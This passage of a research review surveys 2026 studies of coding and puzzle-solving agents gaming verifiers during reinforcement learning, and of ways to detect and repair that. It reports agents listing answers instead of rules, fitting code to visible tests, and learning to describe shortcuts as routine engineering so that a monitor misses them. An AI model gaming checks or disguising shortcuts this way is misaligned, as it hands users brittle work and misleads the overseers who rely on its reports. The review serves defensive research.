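Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested a rerun of this kind on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to write a short rule that explains the directions. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that trains with a red car go east. A model can also just list that train0 goes east and train1 goes west. A verifier that checks only the directions of the trains in the puzzle accepts both answers.

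Their method, isomorphic perturbation testing, checks the same answer again after renaming the trains and cars. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car c1, but the car is still red. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train has its old name. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming and fails afterwards. The earlier probe that changes the number of order 10482 works the same way.

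The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles of increasing difficulty. They ran GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works on a problem before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Puzzles solved with a general rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 55% | 0 |
| Medium | about 68% | 32 |
| High | about 80% | 84 |

Extra effort produced more genuine solutions as well as more shortcuts. About 70% of the high-effort shortcuts were on the hardest quarter of the puzzles, though the paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 for high effort, not 84. Some shortcuts were plain lists, while others looked like rules but named individual cars, so a person skimming the answers could have missed them.

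Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models they believe were trained without verifier rewards, and concluded that training with these rewards causes shortcuts. This comparison is weak because OpenAI doesn't publish its training details, and because two Olmo models trained with verifier rewards also produced no shortcuts. A later Olmo version with longer training produced 13 shortcuts.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one copy on the original puzzles and the other on the renamed ones. The first copy's scores on both versions rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original puzzles then kept rising while its score on the renamed ones levelled off, which left a gap of about 3.5 points (the maximum reward was 10). The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained on renamed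 puzzles.

The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model, and Helff and colleagues don't know whether the result holds elsewhere. Renaming is also an unusually safe change because it can't alter the right answer, whereas most changes to a software project might.

### Rewarding tests that catch wrong repairs

Agents often use their own tests to decide whether a repair is finished, so a test that accepts almost anything can hide a brittle repair. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write stricter tests. For each issue, the agent writes a repair and a test. The training program then alters the repair, for instance by moving a boundary or reversing a condition, and keeps the versions that fail the benchmark's tests, along with other wrong repairs the agent produced for the same issue. The agent gets a higher reward when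 its test catches more of these wrong repairs.

For the sales report, one altered version might swap the day and the month, and another might move every date by a day. A test that checks only whether the report is empty would catch neither.

The main parts of the reward are

reward = 3 × correctness + test quality + small bonuses.

Correctness is 1 if the repair passes the benchmark's tests and 0 otherwise. Test quality is the share of wrong repairs the test catches, plus 0.5 if it catches all of them. The agent loses 0.5 if its test accepts its own wrong repair, and 0.25 if the test rejects a correct one. The terms other than correctness can differ by at most 2.6 in total, so a good test can never give a wrong repair a higher reward than a correct one.

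The table shows results on 270 issues that the researchers kept out of training. The last column shows what share of the repairs that passed the agent's tests were correct.

| Reward | Issues resolved at the first attempt | Accepted repairs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correctness only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correctness and test quality | 40.7% | 38.4% |
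| The same, with extra credit for the lines that caught wrong repairs | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Training with the full reward resolved only nine more issues than training with correctness alone, but it improved the tests considerably. Still, more than half of the repairs that passed those tests were wrong. The main reward for a repair still came from passing a fixed set of tests, so the method trains agents to check their work better but doesn't directly reward code that lasts.

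### Monitoring how the agent earns its reward

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve. Tests are inexpensive to run and fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language models can judge more of it, but agents learn to exploit those judgements. Human experts are reliable but can't review enough attempts. The team concludes that developers have to keep improving the verifier as the agent improves.

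In its software experiment, a monitor examined the full record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour, such as looking up a published fix. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the agent passed with suspicious behaviour fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it passed without such behaviour rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a customer who compared only pass rates would have preferred the agent trained without the monitor.

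The monitor that shaped the training also scored the results, so any shortcut it couldn't recognise counted as clean. Suspicious behaviour is also different from brittleness, since an agent that copies a project's published fix may deliver code that lasts for years. Fitting code to the visible tests is more relevant to brittleness. In a separate review, the team found this in 30% of attempts, and those attempts passed the final tests less often than average.

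The team's work on web pages is closer to a rerun. When the reward came from judges that looked only at the code and screenshots, the agent learned to write longer code to raise its score. Training with a judge that operated each page in a browser led to higher test scores without making the code longer.

### Repairing the checks during training

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to respond when the training program detects a shortcut. In the paper's own method, the attempt that used the shortcut keeps its reward, so the agent gains nothing by disguising what it did. A second model then repairs the check for later attempts. The program accepts the repair only if the task's requirement is unchanged, the shortcut now fails, and known good solutions still pass. It can also apply an accepted repair to similar tasks.

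The training ran for 160 steps on 256 programming tasks whose checks had various weaknesses. The researchers first trained the agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 3,000 examples of shortcuts and 8,000 ordinary solutions so that shortcuts would appear. They then measured how often it genuinely solved 120 unseen tasks.

| Response to a shortcut | Shortcuts during training | Unseen tasks solved at least once in eight attempts |
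|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Withhold the reward if a model reading the full response finds it suspicious | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Withhold the reward if a check of the running code finds a shortcut | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Ignore the attempt | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the check | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Three of these methods almost eliminated shortcuts, so the argument for repairing checks depends on how much more the agent learned. Repairing checks had an advantage of eight tasks out of 120 over ignoring the attempts. The model that read the agent's full response failed to prevent shortcuts because the agent learned to describe them as routine engineering.

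Repairs to the checks also have to start early. When Lu and colleagues began with an agent that already relied on shortcuts, repairing the checks eliminated the shortcuts in training within two steps. But the agent still took shortcuts in about 86% of attempts at unseen tasks with unrepaired checks.

Another of their experiments produced clear brittle successes. The agent couldn't interfere with the tests on its 32 tasks, but each task had only two or three examples. One task used the numbers 3 and 7, both of which have the answer 1. The agent's program returned 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. To catch such programs, the training system ran the passing attempts on five new inputs and added tests for those where the outputs disagreed. This cut shortcuts from 22.3% to 2.1%.

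The researchers had taught this agent to take shortcuts, so the 36.9% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary agents take them. All the tasks were in Python, and the agent submitted its work in a single turn instead of over a long session.

### A comparison that found little harm

Weak tests don't always make an agent worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment that Rajan had called for in an audit of faulty benchmark tests. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems. Some copies were rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and others using about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each set. Zhang fixed the main analysis before seeing the results and decided to accept a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points on unseen problems.

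The copies trained on the extra tests did only 0.20 points better on unseen problems, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference, even though the weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. In longer runs of 800 steps, Zhang found no growth in wrongly rewarded answers, although the data for one model were too imprecise to rule it out.

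Zhang attributes the result to selection. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and some of those mistakes passed the weak tests. A wrong answer that passed earned the same reward as a right one, so the reward did not steer training towards one over the other.

Listing the trains works on every puzzle in the study by Helff and colleagues, so a model that discovers this shortcut can use it again and again, especially when it can't find the rule. In Zhang's problems, the weak tests accepted many unrelated mistakes, and no single trick would have passed all the tests. This difference probably matters. The calculation with 90% and 60% pass rates applies to the puzzles because the shortcut passes more often than an honest attempt, but it doesn't apply to a mistake that passes only occasionally.

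Zhang's models were very small and the problems short, so the result is weak evidence about how current agents would do on long tasks. The final tests also used new problems under the same conditions, so they measured whether code was correct, not whether it would still work on a new machine or after a later edit.

Zhang's study offers a low-effort way to decide which tests to strengthen. Before training, Zhang collected 16 answers to each problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Problems with a high share of such answers also tended to give the most undeserved rewards during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of those rewards. This audit can miss shortcuts that an agent discovers only as it improves. Lu and colleagues tried to repair each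 task's check before training but fixed only 9 of their 256 tasks.

### Average or worst case

A reward that covers several conditions can use the average result or the worst one. Suppose a shortcut passes the original check 90% of the time and then always works under four of five listed conditions but fails under the fifth. A general solution passes the original check 60% of the time and then works under each condition 90% of the time. Averaging favours the shortcut, which earns 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 on average, compared with 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 for the general solution.

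If the agent has to survive all five conditions, the shortcut earns nothing and the general solution earns 0.60 × 0.9⁵ = 0.35, assuming its failures are independent. With 20 conditions, the general solution's reward falls to 0.07, and the agent would seldom see a success to learn from. Mohsin and colleagues used a compromise for their tests, giving partial credit for each wrong repair caught and a bonus for catching them all. A developer could reward an agent in the same way for the conditions it survives.

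### Fitting to the conditions

Agents can fit their work to the conditions in a reward, just as they can to a published list. The tests that Mohsin and colleagues' agent wrote rejected 91% of wrong repairs made with types of alteration used in training, 84% of those made with new types, 79% of those from a model not used in training, and 74% of those that occurred naturally. This steady decline suggests that the agent partly fitted its tests to the alterations it trained on, although natural mistakes may simply be harder to catch. Training still raised the rejection rate for natural mistakes by 12 points.

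Training can use the remedies suggested earlier for published lists, with fresh, hidden cases for each rerun and some types of condition kept back for the final evaluation.

### Penalties for correct work

An agent trained with a faulty rerun condition learns to avoid correct solutions. In the invented example above, suppose that faulty reruns reject 20% of the general solutions that would otherwise survive. The average reward general solutions earn for passing both then falls from 0.54 to 0.432, and the weight needed to favour them rises from 0.38 to about 0.44.

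Even simple checks make such mistakes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct mathematical answers without changing their meaning, then tested whether four answer-checking programs would accept them. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and some rejected an answer because it ended with a full stop. Xin didn't train any models, so the effect of these errors on learning is unknown.

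Extra tests have faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 answers from the main experiment that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only about 48% were definitely wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). Many of the others failed because of an invalid input, a time limit or a fault in the extra tests.

Trying each condition on a trusted solution first, as recommended earlier, is therefore just as important in training. Penalizing tests for rejecting correct work can also help. Mohsin and colleagues tried a variant of their method that reduced the credit for any line of a test that rejected a correct repair. The share of correct repairs that the tests accepted rose from 78% to 84%, and the number of issues resolved did not fall.

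### Training on clean rebuilds

Nobody appears to have trained agents with a reward for full clean rebuilds. The closest work is by Lu and colleagues, who included a check that reran passing code in an isolated environment without the project's data files or extra settings. This check could expose code that depends on a cached file or a credential. Lu and colleagues don't describe reinstalling the packages, so the check might miss an undeclared library.

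This rerun was one of the checks that could take away an attempt's reward, but slow, correct programs often timed out in the isolated environment. Over the whole training run, the penalties hit more than ten times as many valid solutions as shortcuts. A reward for clean rebuilds would need generous time limits, and it would need to retry a failed download before penalising the agent.

Computing time is the other obstacle. Renaming the objects in a puzzle adds almost none, because the verifier checks the same answer again, but the rebuilds of large projects described earlier took about 8 minutes each. At that rate, rebuilding all 40,960 attempts in one of Lu and colleagues' training runs would take about 5,500 hours. Rebuilding only a random half of the passing attempts would cut this time by at least half, and small projects would build faster.

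### Training on later edits

Nobody appears to have used later edits as a reward either, although the tools exist. Patel et al. and Pan et al. used their paired follow-on tasks only for measurement. A training program could reward an agent when a second agent, building on the first agent's code, succeeds at the next task.

The signal would be noisy. If the next agent succeeds half the time, the success rate from four attempts has a standard error of 25 percentage points. The average disadvantage of agent code in those two studies was about 5 points. Training could average out the noise over many tasks, but every reward would require several additional full attempts by an agent.

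A simpler design would give the agent a series of changes to make to the same project and reward each one only if all the earlier tests still pass. Pan and colleagues likewise recommend that agents prioritise preserving earlier behaviour. This design wouldn't need a second version of the code for comparison, but it would still miss faults that no earlier test covers, such as the disabled menu option in Patel and colleagues' example, unless the developer also wrote held-out tests for each change.
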